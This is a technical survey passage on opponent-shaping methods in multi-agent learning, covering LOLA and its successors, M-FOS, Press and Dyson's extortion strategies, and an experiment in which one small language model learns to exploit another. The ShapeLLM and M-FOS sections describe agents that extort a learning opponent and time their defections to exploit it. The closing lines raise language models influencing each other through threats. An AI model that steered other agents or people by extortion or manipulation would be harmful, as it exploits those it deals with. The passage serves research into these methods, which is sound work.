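$$\theta^1 \leftarrow \theta^1 + \delta\, \nabla_{\theta^1} V^1 + \delta\eta \left(\nabla_{\theta^2} V^1\right)^\top \nabla_{\theta^1} \nabla_{\theta^2} V^2$$

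In the last part, the shaping term, $\nabla_{\theta^2} V^1$ measures how a change in the opponent affects agent 1, and $\nabla_{\theta^1} \nabla_{\theta^2} V^2$ measures how agent 1 affects the opponent's change. The term multiplies the two, so if agent 1 is unaffected by what the opponent learns or has no influence over it, the term vanishes and LOLA is the same as naive learning.

The derivation omits a term that full differentiation would produce, since $\nabla_{\theta^2} V^1$ also depends on $\theta^1$. With this term, agent 1 would adapt to the step that the opponent is about to take anyway. Foerster and colleagues dropped it to focus on influencing the direction of that step, and a later method, SOS, restores it.

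A small example shows the update at work. Agent 1 controls a single number $x$, agent 2 controls a single number $y$, and their values are

$$V^1 = -x^2 + 4y, \qquad V^2 = xy - \tfrac{1}{2}y^2$$

Agent 1 is penalised for moving $x$ away from zero and benefits from a large $y$. Agent 2 does best by matching $y$ to $x$. Both numbers start at zero. Agent 1's step size is 0.5 and agent 2's is 0.1.

Agent 1's slope, $-2x$, and agent 2's slope, $x - y$, are both zero, so two naive learners would never move.

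A LOLA agent also takes into account that each unit of $y$ adds 4 to its payoff and each unit of $x$ raises agent 2's slope by 1. Its shaping term is $0.5 \times 0.1 \times 4 \times 1 = 0.2$, so it moves $x$ to 0.2. This immediately lowers its payoff by $0.2^2 = 0.04$. Agent 2 now has a slope of 0.2, so its next step moves $y$ to 0.02, which adds 0.08 to agent 1's payoff.

If both agents keep learning, $x$ stays at 0.2, where the penalty for moving further balances the shaping term, and $y$ gradually climbs to 0.2. Both gain, with agent 1 ending at a value of 0.76 and agent 2 at 0.02. But if agent 1 had set $x$ to 2 and waited for agent 2 to catch up, it would have got 4, and agent 2 would have got 2. LOLA stops so early because it accounts for only one of the opponent's steps, and a small one. Lu, Willi and colleagues (2022), in *Model-Free Opponent Shaping*, call LOLA and related methods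 myopic for this reason.

### Why the shaping term favours tit-for-tat

In a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, the shaping term is zero. If $p$ and $q$ are the two players' probabilities of cooperating, the payoffs in the table given earlier reduce to

$$V^1 = -p + 2q - 2, \qquad V^2 = -q + 2p - 2$$

Cooperating lowers a player's own payoff by 1 and raises the other player's by 2, whatever the other player does. Agent 1 benefits when $q$ rises, but changing $p$ does not affect the slope of the opponent's payoff in $q$, which is always −1. A LOLA agent therefore defects in this game, just as a naive learner would.

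Repetition gives agent 1 some leverage. Suppose it cooperates with probability $c$ after the opponent has cooperated and with probability $d$ after the opponent has defected. An opponent that cooperates now still pays 1, but it raises its chance of receiving 2 in the next round by $c - d$. With a discount factor of 0.96, its net gain is

$$-1 + 0.96 \times 2 \times (c - d)$$

which is positive once $c - d$ exceeds about 0.52. Agent 1's own gradient pushes both $c$ and $d$ down, because cooperating always costs something. The shaping term pushes $c$ up and $d$ down, because a wider gap makes the opponent's next step lean further towards cooperation. It does so even below 0.52, where the opponent still gains by defecting but gains less. Raising $c$ and lowering $d$ as far as they will go produces tit-for-tat.

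The outcome depends on which force is stronger, and the shaping term is proportional to $\eta$, the step size that LOLA attributes to its opponent. Willi, Letcher and colleagues (2022) found in *COLA* that every shaping method they tried ended in mutual defection when the assumed step size was low (0.03). An agent that assumes its opponent learns slowly expects too little change in the opponent's behaviour to justify giving up reward to influence it.

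### What LOLA achieved in experiments

In 50 exact-gradient runs of the iterated prisoner's dilemma, LOLA pairs averaged −1.06 a round and naive pairs −1.98. Foerster and colleagues put the probability of playing tit-for-tat at 81.0% for the LOLA agents and 20.8% for the naive learners. These percentages probably measure how closely the learned policies resembled tit-for-tat, rather than the share of runs that ended in it. If a fifth of the naive pairs had cooperated through tit-for-tat, the naive average would have been about −1.8, and 20.8% of 50 runs is not a whole number. The rewards are therefore clearer evidence of cooperation. When the agents had to estimate their gradients from sampled episodes, LOLA's tit-for-tat figure fell to 66.4% and its average reward to −1.17.

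In a separate comparison, Foerster and colleagues paired different kinds of learner. The table shows the average reward per round for the agent named in each row.

| | Against a naive learner | Against LOLA | Against second-order LOLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Naive learner** | −1.99 | −1.54 | −1.46 |
| **LOLA** | −1.28 | −1.04 | −1.14 |

When a LOLA agent plays a naive learner, it gets −1.28 and the naive learner gets −1.54. The naive learner still does better than it would against another naive learner. An agent that knew only these averages would choose to switch to LOLA against either of the first two opponents.

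Second-order LOLA assumes that its opponent is an ordinary LOLA agent instead of a naive learner. The extra level didn't help, although recursion had helped MBOM. The second-order agent scored −1.17 against LOLA, less than an ordinary LOLA agent scores against the same opponent. Foerster and colleagues took this as a sign that there would be no arms race towards higher orders. But they warned that an adversary using something other than gradients might still exploit LOLA, and Lu and colleagues' M-FOS later did.

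In a tournament against older learning algorithms, LOLA earned the highest average return in the iterated prisoner's dilemma. Several of its opponents were Q-learners, which do not take policy-gradient steps, so LOLA can apparently tolerate a wrong model of how its opponent learns. It finished in the middle of the field in matching pennies, where one player wins if two coins match and the other wins if they differ. Against copies of themselves, LOLA agents almost always learned the game's only equilibrium, playing heads half the time, which naive learners never did with exact gradients. Foerster and colleagues suggest that a LOLA agent anticipates that exploiting a biased player brings a gain now but makes the exploiter an easy target after the next update.

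In the Coin Game, about 80% of the coins that LOLA agents picked up were their own colour, whereas agents that collected coins indiscriminately would get about 50%.

All of these LOLA agents could read their opponent's parameters, which a real adversary would hardly allow. Foerster and colleagues therefore tested a version that estimates the parameters from the opponent's observed actions $u^2$:

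$$\hat\theta^2 = \arg\max_{\theta^2} \sum_t \log \pi_{\theta^2}(u^2_t \mid s_t)$$

This is ordinary opponent modelling, the same kind of action prediction described in the previous section, and the estimate replaces $\theta^2$ in the LOLA update. With the estimate, the share of own-colour coins fell to about 60%, and the agents had only a weak tendency to cooperate. The estimate covers only the opponent's policy, so LOLA still needs the opponent's rewards to predict the direction of the opponent's learning step.

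LOLA did worse in later attempts at the Coin Game. In *Proximal Learning With Opponent-Learning Awareness*, Zhao, Grosse and colleagues (2022) ran LOLA with DiCE, an improved gradient estimator, and their agents quickly learned to defect all the time. They caution that their numbers are not directly comparable with the original ones, but the original 80% result does not seem robust.

### When both agents shape

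The LOLA update is exact only if the opponent is a naive learner, so two LOLA agents playing each other are both wrong about their opponent. This error does no harm in the iterated prisoner's dilemma but leads to very poor outcomes in the Chicken Game.

Two drivers head towards each other, and each can swerve or go straight. If both swerve, both get 0. If only one swerves, that driver loses 1 and the other gains 1. If neither swerves, both lose 100. Lu and colleagues found that a LOLA agent playing this game against a naive learner averages 0.94, while the naive learner averages −0.97. Two LOLA agents average −85.96 each, whereas two naive learners average about 0.

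The one-round game shows where this comes from. If $p$ and $q$ are now the probabilities of going straight, then

$$V^1 = p - q - 100pq, \qquad V^2 = q - p - 100pq$$

Suppose both players start at 0.5. Agent 1's own slope is $1 - 100q = -49$, a strong push towards swerving. Each unit increase in $q$ lowers agent 1's payoff by $1 + 100p = 51$, and each unit increase in $p$ lowers the opponent's slope by 100. The shaping term multiplies these two effects by $\eta$, giving $5100\eta$ in favour of going straight, which outweighs the −49 if $\eta$ is larger than about 0.01. The LOLA agent then moves towards going straight, in effect threatening to crash, because a naive learner would respond by swerving. The other LOLA agent makes the same threat, and neither agent's calculation allows for an opponent that is making threats rather than adapting.

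LOLA's behaviour may also depend on how it is implemented. In Willi and colleagues' experiments on the Chicken Game, LOLA with high assumed step sizes crashed when it used the Taylor expansion but swerved when it differentiated the look-ahead objective exactly. They saw the two versions learn differently only in this game. The finding does not settle the matter, since Lu and colleagues also wrote their LOLA update without the expansion.

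Letcher, Foerster and colleagues (2018), in *Stable Opponent Shaping in Differentiable Games*, had already found a milder case of the same behaviour, which they called arrogant. Their "tandem game" has two riders facing opposite ways on one bicycle. Rider 1 pedals with force $x$ and rider 2 with force $y$, and a negative number means pedalling backwards. In terms of values rather than losses,

$$V^1 = 2x - (x + y)^2, \qquad V^2 = 2y - (x + y)^2$$

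Each rider prefers to pedal forwards, but the two forces have to nearly cancel out for the bicycle to move coherently. Naive learners can settle anywhere on the line $x + y = 1$, where their values add up to 0. LOLA riders cannot stay on this line because each one pushes harder, expecting the other to ease off. With a step size of 0.1, they settle at $x + y = 4/3$, where their values average $-4/9$.

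To prevent this, Letcher and colleagues split the LOLA update into two parts. One part, LookAhead, adapts to the opponent's predicted next step but treats that step as something agent 1 cannot change. It includes the term that Foerster and colleagues had dropped. The other part is the shaping term, which Stable Opponent Shaping (SOS) multiplies by a number $p$ between 0 and 1, recalculated at every update. SOS reduces $p$ when full shaping would move the agent against the LookAhead direction, and also when the agents get close to a point where both naive gradients are zero.

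SOS agents averaged 0 in the tandem game. In the iterated prisoner's dilemma, they played tit-for-tat about as often as LOLA agents, while LookAhead agents mostly defected. LookAhead and LOLA make the same prediction of the opponent's next learning step, so prediction alone does not produce cooperation. The agent also has to treat the opponent's learning as something it can influence.

SOS still assumes a naive opponent, and in the Chicken Game run by Willi and colleagues it crashed along with LOLA. A more principled remedy would be for each agent to assume that the other is shaping too. Raising the order of reasoning one level at a time does not always achieve this. In the tandem game with a step size of 1 and both riders at zero, a naive learner's update is 2, a LOLA agent's is 6, a second-order agent's is 14 and a third-order agent's is 30. The update more than doubles with each order,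 and the series does not converge.

COLA, or Consistent LOLA, skips the climb. Willi and colleagues looked for a pair of update rules, $f^1$ and $f^2$, each of which is the right shaping response to the other:

$$f^1(\theta^1, \theta^2) = \alpha \nabla_{\theta^1} V^1\left(\theta^1,\, \theta^2 + f^2(\theta^1, \theta^2)\right)$$

The equation for $f^2$ mirrors this one, and $\alpha$ is the step size of both agents. COLA represents the two rules as neural networks and trains them to satisfy both equations as closely as possible. COLA agents swerved in the Chicken Game. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to divide ten dollars, and both get nothing if the other refuses. At high step sizes, only COLA agents reliably settled on an even split.

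Willi and colleagues proved that correcting LOLA's mistaken model of its opponent is not enough to prevent arrogance, although researchers had suspected that the mistake was the cause. In the tandem game, even perfectly consistent learning rules can push the players away from the line where naive learners would settle, and COLA agents did leave it in the experiments. Two agents can therefore understand each other's learning rules completely and still both end up worse off because they try to steer each other.

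### Opponents that behave alike but learn differently

LOLA also depends on details of the opponent that do not show in its behaviour. Return to the example with $x$ and $y$, and suppose that agent 2 stores its number as $z$, with $y = 2z$. It still starts at $y = 0$ and its behaviour is the same as before. The values are now

$$V^1 = -x^2 + 8z, \qquad V^2 = 2xz - 2z^2$$

Agent 1 gains 8 for each unit of $z$, and each unit of $x$ raises agent 2's slope by 2. The shaping term is $0.5 \times 0.1 \times 8 \times 2 = 0.8$, so LOLA moves $x$ to 0.8 instead of 0.2.

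Agent 1 is right to respond differently if it can read the opponent's parameters, because an opponent that stores its number as $z$ learns four times as fast. Each unit of $x$ has twice the effect on its slope, and each step in $z$ moves $y$ twice as far. But an agent that has only watched its opponent act cannot tell $y$ from $2z$, and has to pick one when it builds its model. Zhao and colleagues conclude that LOLA is "ill-specified" when combined with opponent modelling.

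Zhao and colleagues showed that LOLA's dependence on how a policy is parameterized is a serious problem in practice. Two neural networks with the same architecture and different weights can compute the same policy, but a single LOLA update turned such a pair into very different policies. In the iterated prisoner's dilemma with one round of memory, LOLA always found tit-for-tat if the policy was a plain list of five probabilities and the settings were well tuned. With a neural network instead, it often ended in permanent defection. When the researchers scrambled the five parameters in a way that still allowed every policy, LOLA never found tit-for-tat.

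Their method, proximal LOLA or POLA, measures the size of a step by how much behaviour changes, not by how far the parameters move:

$$\theta^{1\prime} = \arg\max_{\theta} \left[ V^1\left(\pi_\theta,\, \pi_{\theta^{2\prime}(\theta)}\right) - \beta\, D\left(\pi_{\theta^1} \,\|\, \pi_\theta\right) \right]$$

$D$ measures how much the new policy's action probabilities differ from the old ones, and $\beta$ sets the penalty for that difference. The opponent's anticipated policy, $\pi_{\theta^{2\prime}(\theta)}$, is the result of the opponent taking the same kind of step. The formula depends only on how the two policies behave, so opponents that behave identically produce the same update, and any network that reproduces the opponent's actions can serve as a model of it.

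POLA usually can't find an exact solution, so it approximates one with many small gradient steps. With recurrent networks that remembered the whole game, POLA agents nearly always cooperated with each other in the iterated prisoner's dilemma and defected against an opponent that always defected. In the Coin Game, they came close to the maximum cooperative reward. When they used a model of the opponent learned from its observed actions instead of its true parameters, they cooperated only slightly less in the Coin Game, a much smaller drop than LOLA's. POLA needs a lot of computation because each update requires many simulated games, and Zhao and colleagues gave the agents an exact simulator to play them in.

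POLA achieves this robustness by assuming that all opponents with the same policy and rewards learn in the same way. Real learners can differ, as the agent that stores $y$ as $2z$ shows.

### Shaping through what the opponent values

Aghajohari, Duque and colleagues (2024), in *LOQA*, stopped predicting parameter updates altogether. LOQA (Learning with Opponent Q-Learning Awareness) assumes that the opponent favours actions with higher value for it:

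$$\hat\pi^2(b \mid s) = \frac{\exp Q^2(s, b)}{\sum_{b'} \exp Q^2(s, b')}$$

LOQA uses the opponent's values in its formula, whereas PR2, in the previous section, used the agent's own values in a formula of the same form and so modelled rivals as helpful. The opponent's values depend on how agent 1 plays, so agent 1 can influence the opponent by changing its own play. If agent 1 starts to defect after the opponent defects, defecting becomes less valuable to the opponent, which will defect less often once it learns this. Agent 1 only needs to work out how its policy changes the opponent's returns, which it can estimate from games the two have already played.

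This cut training time to two hours on one graphics processor, compared with eight for POLA. In the Coin Game, LOQA agents averaged a reward of 0.3 per step against each other, while unconditional cooperators would get 0.35. Against an opponent that always defected, they lost only 0.05 per step, about the same as POLA agents.

Duque, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024), in *Advantage Alignment Algorithms*, reduced the same idea to a small change in the ordinary policy gradient. An action's advantage, $A = Q - V$, is the difference between the return it leads to and the return that the agent could expect on average from that situation. Ordinary learners make actions with a positive advantage more likely. Advantage Alignment replaces agent 1's advantage at time $t$ with

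$$A^*_t = A^1_t + \beta\gamma \left( \sum_{k<t} \gamma^{t-k} A^1_k \right) A^2_t$$

The sum in brackets measures how well the game has gone for agent 1 so far, weighting recent moves more heavily. It multiplies $A^2_t$, the opponent's advantage from the current move, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the effect.

Suppose $\gamma$ is 0.9, $\beta$ is 1, and agent 1 is considering a generous move that costs it 1 and benefits the opponent by 2. If its last two moves each had an advantage of +1, the sum is $0.9 + 0.81 = 1.71$, and

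$$A^* = -1 + 0.9 \times 1.71 \times 2 \approx 2.1$$

so the agent becomes more likely to make the move. If both of those advantages had been −1, the same move would score about −4.1, and a move that hurt the opponent would become attractive. An ordinary learner would score the generous move at −1 in both cases. The formula amounts to returning good for good and harm for harm, and Duque and colleagues found that agents trained with it in the iterated prisoner's dilemma ended up playing something close to tit-for-tat.

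Duque and colleagues also proved that the older methods contain versions of this rule. LOQA's shaping term has the same form apart from a weighting factor, and LOLA's is also a sum of products of the two agents' advantages, under a technical condition on the opponent's parameters. They also proved that the extra term in Advantage Alignment is zero at a Nash equilibrium, where neither player can gain by changing its policy alone. Advantage Alignment therefore should not push agents off an equilibrium they have already reached, whereas LOLA does in the tandem game.

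The table compares what the methods take for granted about the opponent.

| Method | How the opponent is supposed to behave | What the agent needs to know about it |
|---|---|---|
| LOLA | Takes one naive gradient step of known size | Rewards; parameters or an estimate of them |
| SOS | Same as LOLA | Rewards and parameters |
| COLA | Shapes in return, by a rule consistent with the agent's own | Rewards and parameters |
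| POLA | Improves its return while changing its behaviour as little as possible | Rewards; policy or a model of it |
| LOQA | Favours actions that are worth more to it | Rewards; action values or an estimate of them |
| Advantage Alignment | Same as LOQA, and learns to increase its return | Rewards, from which the agent estimates advantages |

The later methods need less and less knowledge of how the opponent is built, but all six need its rewards. Their agents therefore don't have to infer what an opponent wants, which was SOM's whole task. This became a problem when Duque and colleagues tested Advantage Alignment in a bargaining game where players normally know only their own valuations of the goods. They made everyone's valuations public because their agents would otherwise have had an unfair advantage over ordinary learners.

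Because Advantage Alignment changes only the advantages, it fits into standard training code and scales to larger problems. *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (2025) describes using it to train language models to cooperate while resisting exploitation.

In February 2026, *Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* applied it to InvestESG, a simulated economy in which companies decide how much of their capital to spend on limiting climate change and investors decide which companies to fund. By default there are five companies and three investors, and a run covers a hundred years. With this many players, the formula adds up the advantages of all the others:

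$$A^{*,i}_t = A^i_t + \beta\gamma \sum_{j \neq i} \left( \sum_{k<t} \gamma^{t-k} A^i_k \right) A^j_t$$

The sum in brackets is the same for every $j$. An agent that has done well therefore favours moves that help all the others, including any that contributed nothing, and one that has done badly favours moves that harm them all. Two-player tit-for-tat avoids this problem because there is only one other player to reward or punish.

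Advantage Alignment agents finished with more total wealth than agents trained with PPO, even when the PPO investors had an added incentive to favour climate-friendly companies. They also reached the same final climate risk while spending less on mitigation. However, the original version of InvestESG was barely a dilemma, since selfish agents already did about as well as any others. The researchers had to make mitigation spending 70 times as effective before selfishness became costly. The result is therefore better evidence that the algorithm can handle a large simulation than that shaping would help real investors cooperate.

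## Learning to steer a learner by trial and error: M-FOS and extortion

LOLA and its successors require an opponent's rewards because they calculate how it will learn. Model-Free Opponent Shaping (M-FOS), which Lu and colleagues introduced in 2022, instead uses trial and error. An M-FOS agent plays against a learner over many episodes, tries different ways of treating it, and keeps those that bring the most reward in the long run.

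### The meta-game

M-FOS plays a second game on top of the ordinary one. Lu and colleagues call it the meta-game, and each of its steps is a whole episode of the underlying game. It has the same parts as any other reinforcement-learning problem:

- The state is the pair of policies that the two players used in the last episode, $(\theta^1_{t-1}, \theta^2_{t-1})$.
- The action is the policy $\theta^1_t$ that M-FOS will use in the next episode.
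- The reward is M-FOS's return from that episode.
- The transition is whatever the opponent's learning algorithm does to the opponent's policy afterwards.

A "meta-policy", $\mu$, picks the actions. Training looks for the $\mu$ that maximises the total over all $T$ episodes:

$$J = \sum_{t} V^1(\theta^1_t, \theta^2_t), \qquad \theta^1_{t+1} \sim \mu(\cdot \mid \theta^1_t, \theta^2_t), \qquad \theta^2_{t+1} = f(\theta^1_t, \theta^2_t)$$

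Here $f$ is the opponent's learning rule. M-FOS never receives $f$ or its derivatives and only experiences the results. The training loop runs as follows:

1. Give both players new random policies.
2. Play one episode.
3. Let the opponent update its policy with its own algorithm, and let the meta-policy choose M-FOS's next policy.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3, for 100 episodes in the small matrix games and 16 in the Coin Game.
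5. Adjust the meta-policy to raise the total return, and start again with new players.

The previous section's example with $x$ and $y$, in which LOLA stopped at a value of 0.76, shows the benefit of a longer horizon. If agent 1 instead sets $x$ to 2 straight away, its value is negative for the first seven steps, because $y$ has not caught up, but averages 3.2 over 100 steps. An agent that tries both approaches and compares their totals will therefore prefer $x = 2$, even though looking one small step ahead shows only a loss.

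Lu and colleagues emphasise that M-FOS needs neither the opponent's learning algorithm nor its reward function. But it needs an opponent that it can reset and train against repeatedly, thousands of times in parallel in the matrix games. A real rival is unlikely to allow this, so in practice a shaper would have to train against a substitute and rely on the rival learning in a similar way.

In the matrix games, M-FOS observes both players' full policies, including all five of the opponent's probabilities in the iterated prisoner's dilemma. In the Coin Game, the opponent is a neural network with far too many parameters to pass on, so M-FOS gets only a record of the last episode and has to get what it needs from the opponent's behaviour. A recurrent network turns this record into a vector that adjusts how a second network plays the next episode. Lee, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering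 Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games*, add that M-FOS observes both players' rewards in this game.

### M-FOS against other learners

Lu and colleagues trained one version of the meta-policy with PPO and another with a genetic algorithm, which generates many random variants of a network and breeds from the best, without any gradients. The table shows average rewards per round in the iterated prisoner's dilemma, with M-FOS's reward listed first. The payoffs are those used throughout (−1 each for mutual cooperation, −2 each for mutual defection). The M-MAML agent learns a good starting policy and then improves it in the naive way.

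| Opponent | M-FOS trained with PPO | M-FOS trained with a genetic algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Naive learner | −0.51, −2.14 | −0.745, −1.69 |
| LOLA | −1.03, −1.02 | −0.73, −2.09 |
| M-MAML | −0.84, −1.52 | −0.67, −1.86 |

The paper's main table reports the better version of M-FOS for each opponent, so the two headline results, −0.51 against a naive learner and −0.73 against LOLA, come from different versions. The PPO version only drew with LOLA, while the version trained without gradients exploited it. Foerster and colleagues had warned about gradient-free adversaries.

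In the Coin Game, M-FOS scored 44.26 against a PPO agent, which scored −24.62. Over the episodes, the PPO agent learned to take more coins of its own colour and leave the others, so M-FOS had taught it some restraint without showing the same restraint itself. When two M-FOS agents played each other, each scored 20.56. M-FOS therefore scored higher by exploiting the PPO agent, but the combined score in that pairing was only 19.64, about half the 41.12 that the two M-FOS agents scored together.

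When two M-FOS agents both learn in the meta-game, each again faces another learner, and the outcome depends heavily on where they start. To get them to cooperate, Lu and colleagues had to train M-FOS only against naive learners at first, then gradually replace those learners with other M-FOS agents. In the iterated prisoner's dilemma, the resulting pairs averaged −1.01 and mostly played tit-for-tat.

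Against a naive learner, M-FOS plays tit-for-tat until the learner cooperates often enough, then alternates between plain defection and something close to extortion. *AI Finds A Way* describes the LOLA and M-FOS results as spontaneous rediscoveries of strategies from game theory, one of which, extortion, had been known for only ten years.

### How a fixed rule can extort

Press and Dyson (2012), in *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent*, showed that one player can single-handedly tie the two players' scores together. They used payoffs of 3 each for mutual cooperation and 1 each for mutual defection. If only one player defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets 0. An extortion strategy for player X enforces

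$$s_X - 1 = \chi\,(s_Y - 1)$$

where $s_X$ and $s_Y$ are the long-run average scores and $\chi$ is the extortion factor. With a factor of 3, X's gain over mutual defection is always three times Y's.

In their example with this factor, X cooperates with probability 11/13 after both players cooperated, 1/2 after only X did, 7/26 after only Y did, and 0 after neither did. The table shows these probabilities with a denominator of 26. The third column subtracts X's previous move from them, counting cooperation as 1 and defection as 0. The last column gives $(s_X - 1) - 3(s_Y - 1)$ for the payoffs of that single round.

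| Last round | X's chance of cooperating next | Change in X's cooperation | $(s_X - 1) - 3(s_Y - 1)$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperated | 22/26 | −4/26 | −4 |
| Only X cooperated | 13/26 | −13/26 | −13 |
| Only Y cooperated | 7/26 | +7/26 | +7 |
| Neither cooperated | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Press and Dyson proved the relation with determinants, but the table allows a shorter argument. X's rate of cooperation cannot keep rising or falling indefinitely, so over a long game the changes in the third column average zero. The last column is always 26 times the third, so it also averages zero, which is the extortion relation. We need no assumption about Y's strategy, so the relation holds for any strategy Y might use.

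If Y always defects, both players end up defecting permanently and get 1 each. If Y always cooperates, X still defects in 4 rounds out of 11, and the scores are 3.73 for X and 1.91 for Y. Y cannot do better than 1.91 against this strategy, and the more Y raises its own score, the more X gets. With a factor of 1, the two players' scores are equal, and tit-for-tat is one of the strategies that enforce this.

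Press and Dyson also let Y learn by making small changes to its strategy that raised its own score, much as a naive learner does. X used a fixed strategy with a factor of 5. In every run they tried, Y ended up cooperating fully, with X scoring 3.94 and Y scoring 1.59. They had no proof that this always happens.

An extortioner is guaranteed the larger share of any gains, but there may be none, so the word "dominate" in their title can mislead. If two players both use a factor of 3, each one's gain must be three times the other's, which is possible only if both gains are zero. Within months, the mathematician Mike Shulman (2012) complained in *Zero-Determinant Strategies in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* that people were hyping the result and, in his view, misinterpreting it.

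### Does it take a theory of mind to resist?

Press and Dyson conclude from this mathematics that "only a player with a theory of mind about his opponent can do better" than accept extortion. Y has a theory of mind about X if he credits her with a strategy of her own and the ability to change it in response to what he does. They call Y an evolutionary player if he adjusts his strategy to raise his own score and does not otherwise consider X's score or strategy.

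If Y knows that X can change her strategy, he has a reason to refuse extortion. He defects, which lowers both players' payoffs, and hopes that X will lower her extortion factor to get him to cooperate again. The game then becomes an ultimatum game, in which X proposes a division and Y accepts or rejects it.

This is theory of mind in a thin sense, since it includes only the idea that the other player's strategy can respond to one's own, without any beliefs or desires. Press and Dyson acknowledge that it is not enough for success. If X has fixed her strategy and no longer adjusts it, Y's refusal achieves nothing, however well he understands her.

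It doesn't seem to be strictly necessary, either. A program with a fixed rule of defecting until it receives equal treatment would get the same concession from a responsive extortioner as a player who had reasoned it out. M-FOS itself lost to this kind of stubbornness in the Chicken Game. After its first update, LOLA usually drives straight and keeps doing so, and M-FOS scored −0.94 to LOLA's 0.87. LOLA won although it wrongly assumes that its opponent is a naive learner. When Lu and colleagues also let M-FOS choose its first policy, so that it could shape LOLA from the start, M-FOS scored 0.5 and LOLA −1.5.

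A weaker version of the claim is more plausible. To know when refusing is worthwhile, a player has to distinguish an extortioner who will give way from one whose strategy is fixed, and it cannot do so from its own current score. But M-FOS fits neither of the two categories. Like an evolutionary player, it only maximises its own return, yet it does so over a period in which the other player's strategy changes in response. If trained against both kinds of extortioner, such an agent might learn when to refuse without being programmed to attribute mental states to other players.

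An agent can exploit a learner without modelling it. The extortioner, for example, needs no theory of mind. Her strategy consists of four probabilities and a memory of one round. Against an evolutionary player, Press and Dyson advise her to go to lunch "leaving her fixed strategy mindlessly in place". They needed to understand learners to design the strategy, but the strategy itself does not represent a learner. Lee and colleagues mention a later method, the Good Shepherd, that also shapes learners with a fixed policy.

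### Why a score below −2 needs a slow learner

The best-known M-FOS result cannot come from a fixed extortion strategy, however. With the payoffs that Lu and colleagues used, mutual defection is worth −2, so the extortion relation becomes

$$s_X + 2 = \chi\,(s_Y + 2)$$

The two sides have the same sign, so the players' average scores are both above −2, both exactly −2, or both below −2. They can't both be below −2, because the two payoffs in any round add up to −2, −3 or −4, so the average scores add up to at least −4. No fixed extortion strategy can therefore push its opponent below −2. The naive learner scored −2.14, which is below −2, while M-FOS scored −0.51, which is above it.

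The learner could have had at least −2 by defecting in every round. It got less because it was still cooperating when M-FOS defected. If the learner has learned to cooperate 90% of the time and M-FOS then switches to pure defection, the learner averages −2.9 for that episode and M-FOS averages −0.2. The learner's next update makes it cooperate less, but one gradient step is too small to make it defect consistently. Before it learns to do so, M-FOS returns to its extortion-like policy, which rewards cooperation, and the learner starts to cooperate more again.

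The two players' scores differ by 1.63 points a round. Only rounds in which exactly one player defects contribute to the difference, at 3 points each, so M-FOS must have defected against a cooperating learner in at least 54% of rounds, if all rounds count equally.

Lu and colleagues tested this explanation by training M-FOS against an opponent that was not slow to adapt. This opponent sees M-FOS's next policy in advance and takes a thousand gradient steps towards the best response to it. M-FOS could no longer exploit a delay in the opponent's learning, and instead learned something close to true extortion, scoring −0.71. If the opponent cooperated fully, that score corresponds to an extortion factor of about 3. A fixed extortion strategy can earn at most −0.5 in this game, and it approaches that score only as the opponent's incentive to cooperate falls to zero.

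The genetic-algorithm version looks more like ordinary extortion. It scores −0.745 to the naive learner's −1.69, about what a fixed strategy with an extortion factor of 4 would produce against an opponent that nearly always cooperates. The PPO version needed more than a fixed rule, because the right moment to switch depends on how much the learner has learned. M-FOS has to track the opponent's state in some form, although in this game that only means reading five numbers.

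### Language models as shapers

M-FOS uses one network to play and another to decide how to play. SHAPER, the method in *Scaling Opponent Shaping to High Dimensional Games*, merges the two into a single recurrent network that keeps its memory from one episode to the next. *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (October 2025) adapts the idea to transformer-based language models. These have no such memory, so the paper's method, ShapeLLM, writes the memory into the prompt.

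Both players were copies of gemma-2-2b-it, a small open model. Each received a description of the game and the outcome of the last round, and answered with a single token, such as "C" or "D". The shaper's prompt also contained a running tally of outcomes, for example "CC: 1, CD: 1, DC: 2, DD: 3". In each trial the models played five episodes of 20 rounds. The opponent updated after every episode using PPO, while the shaper updated only after the whole trial, to raise its total reward. The tally continued through all five episodes, so the shaper had information about the effects of the opponent's learning, though it had no access to the opponent's parameters.

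The researchers then had each trained pair play 100 games. The table shows average rewards per round.

| Game | Two naive learners | Shaper | Shaper's opponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 1.00, 1.00 | 3.96 | 0.10 |
| Matching pennies | −0.03, 0.03 | 0.99 | −0.99 |
| Chicken | 2.00, 2.00 | 2.98 | 1.01 |
| Stag hunt | 1.30, 1.30 | 3.96 | 3.96 |
| Prisoner's dilemma with a bonus | 1.00, 1.00 | 5.88 | 2.86 |

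In this prisoner's dilemma, each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 4 and the other player gets 0. In almost every round, therefore, the shaper defected and its opponent cooperated. Fixed extortion could achieve at most 3.67 with these payoffs. The shaper had begun training with a high rate of cooperation, cut it sharply, held it steady for a while to keep the opponent cooperating, and then slowly reduced it further.

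The opponent could have got at least 1 a round by always defecting. Perhaps it never discovered this because PPO learns only from actions the agent takes, so an agent that rarely defects learns little about the reward for defecting. The pair played the 100 games after training had ended, so the results do not show whether the opponent would have recovered with more training. In matching pennies, where the result was just as lopsided, random play would have given the opponent an average of zero, so its moves must have become almost perfectly predictable.

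Shaping benefited both players in the last two games. In the stag hunt, both players do best if they both hunt stag, but hunting hare is safer, and 90% of naive pairs ended up hunting hare. With a shaper, all pairs hunted stag. In the last game, the researchers raised the shaper's payoff for mutual cooperation from 3 to 6, and the shaper then got its opponent to cooperate. The same algorithm produced exploitation or cooperation depending on what the shaper was rewarded for.

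To test whether the extra information in the prompt could explain all these results, the researchers gave one of two naive learners a tally that restarted each episode. In the prisoner's dilemma, both players still got exactly 1, so a tally within the episode is not enough. The shaper's tally lasted across episodes and its reward covered the whole trial, and the experiment does not separate the effects of these two differences. When the prompt showed the payoffs in a table instead of sentences, the shaper still exploited its opponent, but less strongly, getting 3.50 to the opponent's 0.53.

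These experiments used one small model from 2024 and games with two possible moves, and the models could not talk to each other. In ordinary use, language models could also influence each other through promises, threats and explanations.

### Learning about the opponent within a single game

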